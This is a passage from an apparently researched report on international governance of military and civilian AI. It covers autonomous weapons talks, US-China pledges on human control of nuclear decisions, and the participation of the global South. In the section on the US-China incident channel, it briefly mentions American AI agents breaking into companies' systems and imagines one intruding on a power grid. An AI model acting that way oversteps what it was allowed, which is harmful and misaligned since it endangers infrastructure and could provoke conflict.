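The last measure is a modest safeguard against loss of control. The declaration also has a wide scope. It defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, according to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, so it applies to repair software as well as drones. But it has no deadline, inspections or penalties, and each government judges its own compliance.

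Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that the number of endorsers rose from 31 in early November 2023 to 47 later that month. It reached 58 by late 2024. China and Russia were not among them. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that they objected more to US authorship than to the content. That is a guess, but China had signed a similar text from a Dutch-hosted summit in February 2023, which gives it some support.

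The revision also removed an important commitment from the February version, under which states would have kept humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The November version does not mention nuclear weapons.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Dutch-hosted meeting was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). South Korea hosted the second in September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026.

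| Summit | Document | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 states | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 states | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 states at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The first two totals come from RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. Press counts differ slightly. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that China signed the first of the two earlier texts while recommending that states work through the UN instead. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* gives the impression that China rejected both.

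The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises the Seoul blueprint as a set of principles on international law, human control and accountability. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse it. Chinese officials gave no detailed reason, though their earlier preference for the UN is a likely one.

Governments at the A Coruña summit considered 20 principles. According to Dawn, these included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments, robust testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Even though that condition lets governments withhold whatever they choose, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several attendees, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries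 reluctant to sign joint agreements.

The drop was smaller than it first appeared, because ten more countries signed later. The list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan and the Philippines, but only three of the nine nuclear-armed states: France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth summit, and thinks that any future summit would have to do more than produce another document.

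### The call for a treaty, and the votes of 2024

Many governments wanted binding rules, at least for autonomous weapons. In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target, the amount of force, and where, when and for how long an army could use them. It would also require that a person be able to step in and switch them off.

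They base their argument on the laws of war, which require a commander to judge before an attack whether it will distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will attack can't make that judgement.

About 120 states supported a binding treaty in 2024. The General Assembly voted on two related resolutions that December.

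| | Resolution 79/62 | Resolution 79/239 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lethal autonomous weapons | AI in the military domain generally |
| Date | 2 December 2024 | 24 December 2024 |
| For | 166 | 159 |
| Against | 3 (Belarus, North Korea, Russia) | 2 (North Korea, Russia) |
| Abstained | 15 | 5 |
| Result | Two days of consultations in New York in 2025 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |

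The vote margins overstate how united governments were, because neither resolution opened treaty negotiations. The United States voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 but against a similar one a year later.

The consultations in New York were useful mainly because any UN member could attend. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Its members limit particular weapons by adding protocols. In 1995, for example, they banned lasers designed to blind people before armies used them widely. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped to do something similar, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

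### The November 2026 review conference

Diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years when the convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the week:

1. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
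2. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One suggestion replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
3. On Friday afternoon, delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. It no longer said that the instrument would be binding.
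5. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding. States now have until 2028 to do this, and they missed the 2026 deadline that Guterres and Spoljaric proposed. In its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay because armies are already using AI to choose targets.

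Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition, and Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, also blames Israel. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, says the United States and Russia both weakened the text. But his account of the last night is mainly about Russia, which had also blocked the agenda on the first day. The evidence therefore suggests that responsibility for the weak text was shared, but that Russia did more to prevent a compromise at the end.

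American officials have argued for years that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. They are right that an unlawful attack stays unlawful when a machine carries it out. But the law does not specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon, so an army that supervises every strike and one that sends out drones for days at a time can both claim to comply.

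Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could now negotiate elsewhere, either through the General Assembly, where a majority can start talks, or in a separate conference. A group of governments used a separate conference to ban anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, after the convention's members had failed to agree on a ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but legal trade in those mines almost stopped. Several European states near Russia have since left that treaty because they felt threatened. An autonomous weapons treaty would probably face the same pressure, and it would not bind the countries that blocked the talks in Geneva.

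### From Geneva to Lima

The United States and China dealt with nuclear weapons separately. Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The two sides came to the talks with different aims. The United States sent technology specialists from the White House and State Department, who raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. A diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation, which complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two countries issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

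The best-known result of this channel came from the presidents' meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, not from the talks themselves. The two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, but China had not done so publicly before. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes the statement as renewing a commitment, which is accurate only for the United States.

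The statement has value as a common position. If either government later put a machine in charge of launching its missiles, it would break a public promise its president made to a rival. Neither country gave up much by making that promise, however, because neither is known to have wanted such a machine.

### What the nuclear sentence leaves open

The sentence covers the decision itself, but AI could affect many steps before and after it. A framework published with Biden's National Security Memorandum in October 2024 set a stricter rule for American government agencies. According to Liang, it bans removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies cannot get a waiver.

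| Step | What AI might do | Lima statement | American rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Identify a missile launch from satellite data | Not mentioned | Human required if the step is critical to informing the president |
| Decision support | Compare options and predict the enemy's response | Not mentioned | Human required if the step is critical to informing the president |
| Decision | Order a launch | Human control | Human required |
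| Execution | Pass on the order or choose a missile's route | Unclear | Human required if the action is critical |
| Ending the use of nuclear weapons | Recommend or order a halt | Not mentioned | Human required if the action is critical |

Early warning is the most serious omission. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

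Suppose a modern AI system analyzed the data and reported to the leadership that an attack was 98% certain. If the president then ordered a launch, the government would have kept the Lima promise of human control, because the president made the decision personally. But the president might have only a few minutes, and people under that pressure tend to trust a machine that reports high certainty. Formal control is a much weaker safeguard when the person deciding cannot check the facts independently.

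Good software might have recognised the reflections in 1983 and prevented the alarm, so a blanket ban on AI in early warning could make some mistakes more likely. A more sensible rule would require a separate source of evidence, such as ground radar, and a person with enough time and authority to question the software, neither of which the Lima statement requires.

The promise is also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside whether software in a command bunker gives advice or makes decisions, and neither government would let a rival examine that software. Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, was not part of the agreement.

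### Contact under Trump

Official contact on AI produced little in 2025 but grew quickly in 2026. Trump visited Beijing in May. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* says that participants discussed technology only lightly. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) is more positive and says the meeting put the subject on a more practical footing.

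In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first under that trade mechanism, but the two governments had already met on AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two presidents agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost the same. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

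A quick call over the incident channel could prevent retaliation if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid and officials in Beijing mistook the intrusion for a deliberate attack. American agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer. But American officials would first have to know what the agent had done, and their Chinese counterparts would have to answer and believe them. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

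US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

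### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". If both governments accept this, it would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

The evidence for an agreement comes only from the American side, however. Bessent's remarks appear in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and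 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

Bessent also described it in two ways with different consequences. He said humans must be involved in "any" military decision by AI, which would bar an army from sending out a drone that chooses its own targets. But he also said that no major operation should be "launched" without a human. A general could meet that condition by approving an offensive and then leaving thousands of drones to choose whom to attack.

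The timing suggests that the American government prefers the looser reading. The Shenzhen meeting took place while diplomats in Geneva were arguing over autonomous weapons, and two days later the United States and Russia had the weak text they wanted. A government that intended to keep a person involved in every attack would have had less reason to resist a binding rule requiring this.

Neither the Reuters report nor Xinhua's describes a separate session of the AI dialogue, which both governments had scheduled for November. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

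### Speed and absence

Direct talks suit a danger that two governments can largely control themselves. American and Chinese leaders command their own nuclear forces, so they can change how those forces work without anyone else's approval. They reached the Lima statement a year after agreeing to hold talks on AI, while the weapons convention spent 13 years without starting treaty negotiations. Leaders can also admit worries in a small, private meeting that they would not raise in front of 190 other governments.

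The United States and China moved that quickly partly because they agreed to so little. The Lima statement does not define control, set a timetable or provide a way to check compliance, and negotiating those terms would have taken much longer. Comparing it with the weapons talks is therefore a little unfair to the diplomats in Geneva, who were trying to write law.

A nuclear war between the United States and China would affect every other country. Smoke from burning cities could reduce harvests worldwide, and people in Brazil or Nigeria could go hungry because of a false alarm in a system that their governments had never discussed with the country that owned it. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines host American forces and could become targets much sooner. None of these countries took part in the talks in Lima or Shenzhen, and they have no right to learn what the two powers tell each other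 through the incident channel.

Including more countries in the talks would not have solved this by itself. Countries without nuclear weapons can't remove AI from another country's command system, and demanding to inspect it might have ended the talks. But the United States and China could brief other countries on how they interpret human control without revealing military secrets, and invite other nuclear-armed states to make the same promise.

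States without nuclear weapons have tried to open the discussion. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. Several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, voted against it.

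## Countries outside the leading group: who was left out and what they did

Every UN member could vote on AI in nuclear command systems in 2025, but most agreements on civilian AI began with a much smaller group. In September 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI measured how small. It took seven agreements made outside the UN and counted how many of them each of the 193 UN members had joined:

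- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the Council of Europe convention, counted by who took part in the drafting group (2022–2024)
- a G7 ministers' statement on the Hiroshima Process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024).

| Agreements joined | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
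|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

The seven countries with a full score were the members of the G7. The 118 that scored zero were mostly in the global South: 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The remaining country was one of the 23 Eastern European states. None of the 29 states in the UN's Western group, which includes Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United States, scored zero.

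Nine of the 118 missing countries were among the 60 leading countries in a 2023 ranking of AI capacity, according to slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, so lack of technology doesn't fully explain their absence.

### How the result depends on the rules

The leading group has seven members partly because the sample includes the G7 statement, which only the seven G7 countries could join. Two other countries belonged to all six of the remaining initiatives.

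The Advisory Body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, all three of which nearly every government had approved. It did not count a country as taking part in an agreement if only the EU or the African Union had joined on its behalf. Other choices would have produced quite different headline findings.

| Rule | Countries in every agreement | Countries in none |
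|---|---|---|
| As published | 7 | 118 |
| Leave out the G7 statement | 9 | 118 |
| Count membership through the EU | 31 | 118 |
| Count membership through the African Union | 7 | 70 |
| Add the UNESCO and General Assembly texts | 6 or 7 | 0 |

Adding the three UN texts removes the 118 altogether but hardly changes the gap. A typical G7 country would have ten agreements and a typical African country three, instead of seven and none. (The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, so strictly it would have nine.)

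Counting EU membership as participation makes the inequality look worse. The EU was involved in all seven agreements, so its 27 members would join Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States as participants in all of them. The number of countries involved in none would stay at 118, because every EU state had already taken part in the Council of Europe talks.

After the UN texts, the African Union's membership of the G20 makes the largest difference to how many countries count as included. Counting it would place all 48 of the African states in at least one agreement. That would be generous, though, because the African Union joined the G20 in 2023, four years after the group adopted its AI principles.

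The count therefore supports only the narrow claim that most governments in Africa and Asia had no direct part in seven influential agreements. Politicians have used it to make broader claims. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, Morocco's UN ambassador, Omar Hilale, cited the figure of 118 and said that most of humanity was "simply absent from the rooms where the rules are being written", according to iAfrica's *Morocco’s UN envoy calls for inclusive global AI governance*. But China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria had each joined at least one of the seven agreements, so well over half of humanity lived in countries that had taken part.

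The count of 118 countries outside all seven agreements was out of date by the time of the New Delhi Declaration, which 89 countries supported. Only 75 countries had joined any of the seven agreements, so even if all 75 supported the declaration, a dozen or so of its supporters must have come from the 118.

### Why a signature says little about influence

The Advisory Body counted three agreements joined by Indonesia and two by China, but Indonesia did not have more influence over AI than China, which had its own frontier developers and forums. A country's count can also be low because its government chose not to join, as when Brazil and China stayed out of the Seoul statement after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration.

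An initiative can score high on inclusion even if countries outside the leading group had little influence over its text. The host of a summit usually writes the first draft, so it has already decided whether the meeting will be about frontier models or development before other governments see the text. Six of the seven entries in the sample record only who endorsed the result. The Council of Europe entry records who was present for the drafting, but some of those present had no vote.

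Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the Advisory Body, complained that the United Arab Emirates was not at the table for the most relevant discussions, despite its strength in AI. The National's *How AI bias is impacting the Global South* (2024) reports her remark but does not mention that the country had endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Artigas was wrong that the country did not attend, though it may well have been left out of the drafting.

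The table separates the questions that a count of signatures runs together.

| Initiative | Who may join | Who drafted it | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | No other state | The White House | Possibly safer American models |
| EU AI Act | EU members | EU institutions | Possibly safer models, but companies must comply to sell in the EU |
| Council of Europe convention | States that negotiated it; others by unanimous invitation once it is in force | 46 members and the EU, with 11 other states that had no vote | Nothing directly |
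| Bletchley and Seoul texts | Governments the host invites | The hosts, with changes from other governments | The International AI Safety Report, free to read |
| G7 code | Any developer can follow it; other governments can join the Friends Group | G7 members and the EU | Companies' published reports |
| OECD principles | States that accept them | Mainly OECD members | Shared definitions and policy studies |
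| Network of safety institutes | Governments the members admit | Nine countries and the EU | Published test methods, some for languages such as Swahili |
| UN resolutions and Global Digital Compact | All UN members | A lead government or appointed diplomats, then all members | No state is outside; poorer members have a promise of help, without an amount |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any state may apply | Mainly China | Some Chinese training open to developing countries generally |

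Outsiders mostly receive information, which costs the members little to share. None of these initiatives entitles a non-member to money or computing power.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI acknowledges that countries can join the OECD principles, the G7 process and the Council of Europe convention later, but doubts that this will broaden representation fast enough. Countries that join late also have to accept a finished text. That may suit a government that wants good rules without the expense of negotiating them, but it is a poor substitute for taking part in the negotiations if a government's main concerns were never on the agenda.

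### Diplomats, money and computers

Even countries entitled to take part in international AI meetings can have trouble sending someone. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists the practical obstacles. Most AI meetings take place in rich countries, which are expensive to travel to, and African officials don't always hear about them in time. Some discussions are too technical for the people their governments can send. Africans with the right expertise often do attend, but the African Union considers this part of the continent's brain drain.

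The UN has only partly solved these problems. Its Global Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, although the Advisory Body had suggested holding some sessions in the global South. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that these locations could create financial, travel and visa barriers. In April 2026, three months before the first Dialogue, the Group of 77, the UN coalition of 134 developing countries, was still asking about travel support and interpretation. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) also urged the organisers not to hold sessions at the same time, because many members have small delegations.

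CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, so the barriers evidently did not keep most governments away. They matter more during months of negotiation, when a large foreign ministry can assign lawyers and engineers to a draft, while a small one may have a single diplomat who also covers several other subjects.

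Including more countries in meetings is easier than sharing computing power with them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found only one African country among the hosts of the world's top 300 high-performance computing clusters, and two countries had half of the world's hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. People around the world also mostly use American models. The Third World Network, a civil society organisation, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American language models received about 93% of visits to the main sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%. A government whose citizens depend on foreign models has little bargaining power, because the developer can usually do without that country's market.

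The Advisory Body estimated that helping poorer countries with skills, data and computing would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. That was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. Existing funds were much too small or had other purposes. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports development projects, had received $83,155 from private companies since 2017. Its new programme for digital policy had funded one $250,000 project.

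A survey for the Advisory Body in August 2024 helps to explain why many of these governments talk about development before rules. About 70 experts rated 13 barriers to using AI for growth and development in poorer countries, on a scale from 1 to 5. Poor infrastructure ranked first at 4.46, followed by lack of computing power at 4.44. Lack of international governance and standards ranked last at 3.71. The survey asked about economic and social benefits, which favoured infrastructure and computing power over safety rules, but ministers with small budgets face much the same question.

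### The Group of 77

The Group of 77 lets small delegations share the work. One country usually negotiates for the rest, as Kenya did during eight months of talks on the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue, so a government with no AI specialist can rely on colleagues who have read every draft. The group also has more than two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly, enough to pass a resolution if its members vote together.

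However, the group mainly wants money and technology that other countries own, which it cannot obtain by voting. Surasky (2024) describes its traditional demands in the talks on the Global Digital Compact as more finance, technology transfer, help with skills and a central role for the UN. In June 2025, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), the group refused to support a draft on the panel and Dialogue and asked for arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.

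Two months later the G77 accepted a text that gave it only part of what it wanted. The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) lists its other aims, including a meaningful part in nominating the panel and a clear outcome for the Dialogue. It largely failed to get either.

At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, Uruguay spoke for the group and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) has four requests:

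- permanent capacity-building that strengthens universities, regulators and research centres, instead of isolated training courses
- working arrangements for voluntary finance
- a Dialogue that leads to partnerships and technical help
- closer coordination among the UN's AI bodies.

The group supported human oversight and safe, trustworthy AI, but said nothing about catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of control. It quoted the scientific panel's new report as proof that computing power and expertise were highly concentrated, but did not mention the report's warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

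This silence probably reflects how the group works as well as what its members think. A statement for 134 countries has to keep close to what they already agree on, and they have agreed on finance and technology transfer for decades. In April the group had also wanted the Dialogue to cover the energy and water that data centres use, the mining of minerals for AI, and "unilateral coercive measures". China uses the last phrase when it complains about export controls, but other members under American sanctions, such as Cuba and Iran, have their own reasons to include it.

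In the Advisory Body's poll of May 2024, experts from outside the Western group were more concerned than Western experts about 12 of 14 possible harms from AI. One of the widest gaps was over unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, which non-Western experts rated at 3.28 out of 5, compared with 2.95 among Western experts. African experts were the most concerned about AI's harms overall, and those from Asia and the Pacific were the least. The respondents came from the UN's own networks and spoke only for themselves, so the poll can't show what governments think, but it suggests that worry about losing control of AI is not mainly Western.

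### Africa's continental strategy

African ministers adopted the African Union's AI strategy in Accra in July 2024. It covers all 55 member states but creates no legal duties, and each government is responsible for carrying it out. At the time, only six African countries had a separate national AI strategy.

The African Union's strategy aims to use AI for development, build capabilities, reduce risks, attract investment and cooperate across borders. Its priorities include agriculture, health, education and climate adaptation. The Union wants foreign partners to help with data, computing and skills, but says that most investment should come from African governments and companies, so that the continent controls its own systems. It estimates that generative AI could add $110 billion to $220 billion a year to African economies if they captured 5% of the worldwide gain predicted by the consultancy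 McKinsey. Capturing that share is far from certain, because only about 40% of people in Africa were online in 2023.

The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. Governments and the African Union are to spend the first two years on laws, national strategies and fundraising. A review follows in 2027, and work on the main projects begins in 2028. This order makes sense for countries that lack the institutions to run such projects, but the largest benefits would arrive after several more generations of AI models.

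The African Union's plan has no budget. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argues that the Union treats its lack of infrastructure as a reason to make policy, because a strategy can attract money and help to build institutions. That is a reasonable defence, given that the Union could not pay for most of what the plan proposes. It also means that readers can fairly judge the plan later by how much money it has attracted.

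The African Union's main list of AI risks includes bias, job losses, election manipulation, environmental damage and the misuse of indigenous knowledge, but not biological weapons or loss of control. A separate section on safety, closer to the concerns of the Bletchley summit, covers cyber attacks, AI in critical infrastructure and weapons, and software that wrongly predicts a conflict. If one country prepares for war because of such a prediction, its neighbour may do the same, and the software will then count those preparations as further evidence. The African Union cites a British government paper for its list of threats from generative AI.

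The strategy also makes one recommendation on the most extreme dangers, which is that the African Union Commission, the organisation's executive body, should lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It does not specify what position the Commission should take. The African human rights commission had gone further on loss of control in 2021, when it called on states to keep AI under human control and to make this a human rights principle.

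African governments have since made more declarations and started looking for partners. The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape* reports that 49 countries endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. The declaration proposed a $60 billion African AI fund, many times the UN experts' estimate for the whole developing world. In April 2026 the African Union's Peace and Security Council adopted a communiqué on AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The communiqué addressed a subject on which the strategy had called for more research.

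The search for partners can also leave countries dependent on foreign companies. In February 2026 the African Union (2026) signed an agreement with Google on AI infrastructure and skills, and said it would build Africa's "sovereign digital capacity". Google can provide training and cloud computing sooner than most African governments, but a country that builds its public services on one company's cloud may find it hard to leave. South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, warned of this kind of dependence in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It noted that foreign companies may even train AI systems on a country's own national data.

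Europe has helped African countries less than they might have expected. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* says that the EU's proposal to delay much of its AI Act raised doubts about whether the law is a useful model for African countries.

### Southeast Asia's guide

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is mainly for companies and other organisations that use AI, with some recommendations for governments. ASEAN usually acts by consensus and avoids interfering in its members' affairs. Its members range from Singapore, one of the world's best-prepared countries for AI, to Laos and Myanmar.

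The guide draws heavily on Singapore's earlier framework. An organisation estimates how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then decides how closely people should supervise it. For instance, a doctor might have to approve every diagnosis, while a shopping site could let software recommend products without review. This is sensible advice for ordinary uses, but it doesn't help much with a frontier model, because the organisation using the model can't judge dangers that even its developer may have missed.

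ASEAN added a guide to generative AI in January 2025, covering false answers, deepfakes, fraud, privacy, copyright and bias. Neither this guide nor the earlier one sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities or provides for a catastrophe. In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders backed a regional AI safety network, which could eventually give smaller members access to testing that they could not afford alone.

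Some members wanted firmer rules than the region could agree on. Vietnam's AI law, for example, took effect in March 2026.

### Latin American declarations

Latin American governments began with ethics in October 2023, when representatives of 20 countries agreed on the Santiago Declaration. It builds on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and promotes regional cooperation on AI rules and skills. In 2024, ministers issued further declarations in Cartagena, Colombia, and Montevideo, Uruguay, stressing human rights, education, cultural diversity and a stronger regional voice. None of the declarations created binding duties or a system for testing frontier models.

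The region has been much firmer about weapons. In February 2023, at a conference in Costa Rica, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, eight months before the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross made their joint appeal. Most of these states had no prospect of building such weapons.

Cooperation has also produced some technology. In February 2026 Chile's national AI centre launched Latam-GPT, an open language model developed with partners across the region. The model uses more local material than most American ones, and researchers can study and adapt it. However, its developers started from an existing Meta model, so it reduced the region's dependence on foreign AI but did not end it.

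### India

India belongs to the global South, but it has a large software industry and had joined four of the seven agreements in the Advisory Body's sample. Its government wants India to build AI as well as use it, and in March 2024 approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.25 billion over five years. Much of the money pays for computing power that start-ups and universities can rent at subsidised prices.

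India has been cautious about regulating AI, partly because of an early mistake. On 1 March 2024 the government told technology platforms to get permission before releasing AI models that were still unreliable or under test. Start-ups protested that this would stifle them, and the government, which was trying to catch up with the leading countries, dropped the requirement two weeks later.

India announced a national AI safety institute in January 2025. Guidelines published that November rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. They list loss of control, malicious use and threats to national security among the risks, but set no compute threshold and require no approval before a model's release.

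India used the 2026 AI Impact Summit to present itself as a voice for developing countries. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) praised the summit for showing how these countries' concerns could be central to the global agenda. That praise is fair to the agenda, but the summit only made a start on the South Centre's larger aim of connecting such meetings to the UN's work.

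At the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. India has stayed out of China's new AI organisation.

### Brazil

Brazil has combined public investment with plans for binding rules. In July 2024 its government presented an AI plan worth about 23 billion reais, or $4 billion, over four years. The plan includes a supercomputer and AI for health, education and other public services. That December the Senate passed a bill that includes provisions on systemic risk from general-purpose models. The bill defines that risk mainly by the effect on people's rights, whereas the EU's law and code also name weapons and loss of control.

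Brazil has tried to move discussions of AI governance into groups where developing countries have more weight. It chaired the G20 in 2024 and put AI's effects on inequality and development on the agenda. In July 2025 it hosted a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Russia. The leaders' statement on AI supported a central role for the UN and each country's right to make its own rules. The statement was mainly about access, sovereignty and fair participation, and set no limits on dangerous models.

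### Different priorities, and a refusal to choose

These governments agree that a few countries should not write all the rules, but disagree on what the rules should do. For many African states and the Group of 77, the most urgent problem is that people lack electricity, computers and skills. Brazil and Vietnam also want legal limits on companies. Costa Rica has campaigned for a ban on some autonomous weapons, while India has been wary of any rule that might slow its industry.

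Civil society critics question whether access should come first. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* disputes the assumption that more AI is always desirable and that limited access is simply a gap to fill. It points out that the Geneva meeting prioritized opportunities and capacity over safety and human rights. The objection has some force, because a hospital that adopts an unreliable diagnostic system could be worse off than one that has none. But governments can only decide for themselves whether to adopt such a system if they have people who can test it, so some spending on capacity is also spending on safety.

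Many countries have avoided choosing between the United States and China by joining whichever initiatives they find useful. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes that the United States started, but has also signed up to China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Brazil, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, has signed up to the Chinese organization too. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members signed up to it in July 2026, but the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand did not. Thailand's prime minister still went to Shanghai for the opening of China's AI conference, according to Jiemian News' *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

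This approach is rational for a country that needs American cloud services and Chinese open models, and it gives each power a reason to make a better offer. Its main drawback is the demand on staff time, since every additional forum means more meetings, drafts and reports for ministries that are already short of staff. It could also become harder to maintain if Washington makes access to chips depend on whether a country has joined China's organisation.

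## How far the initiatives addressed catastrophic risk, and how fast

A country can belong to half a dozen of these initiatives and still have little protection against a dangerous model, because membership may not require anyone to act. The table shows how 13 texts did on the checks for urgency.

| Text | Names catastrophic harm or loss of control? | Trigger | Duty | After a breach | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
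| US Executive Order 14110 | Yes, both | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Report plans, security and test results | Possible civil and criminal penalties | January 2024; revoked January 2025 |
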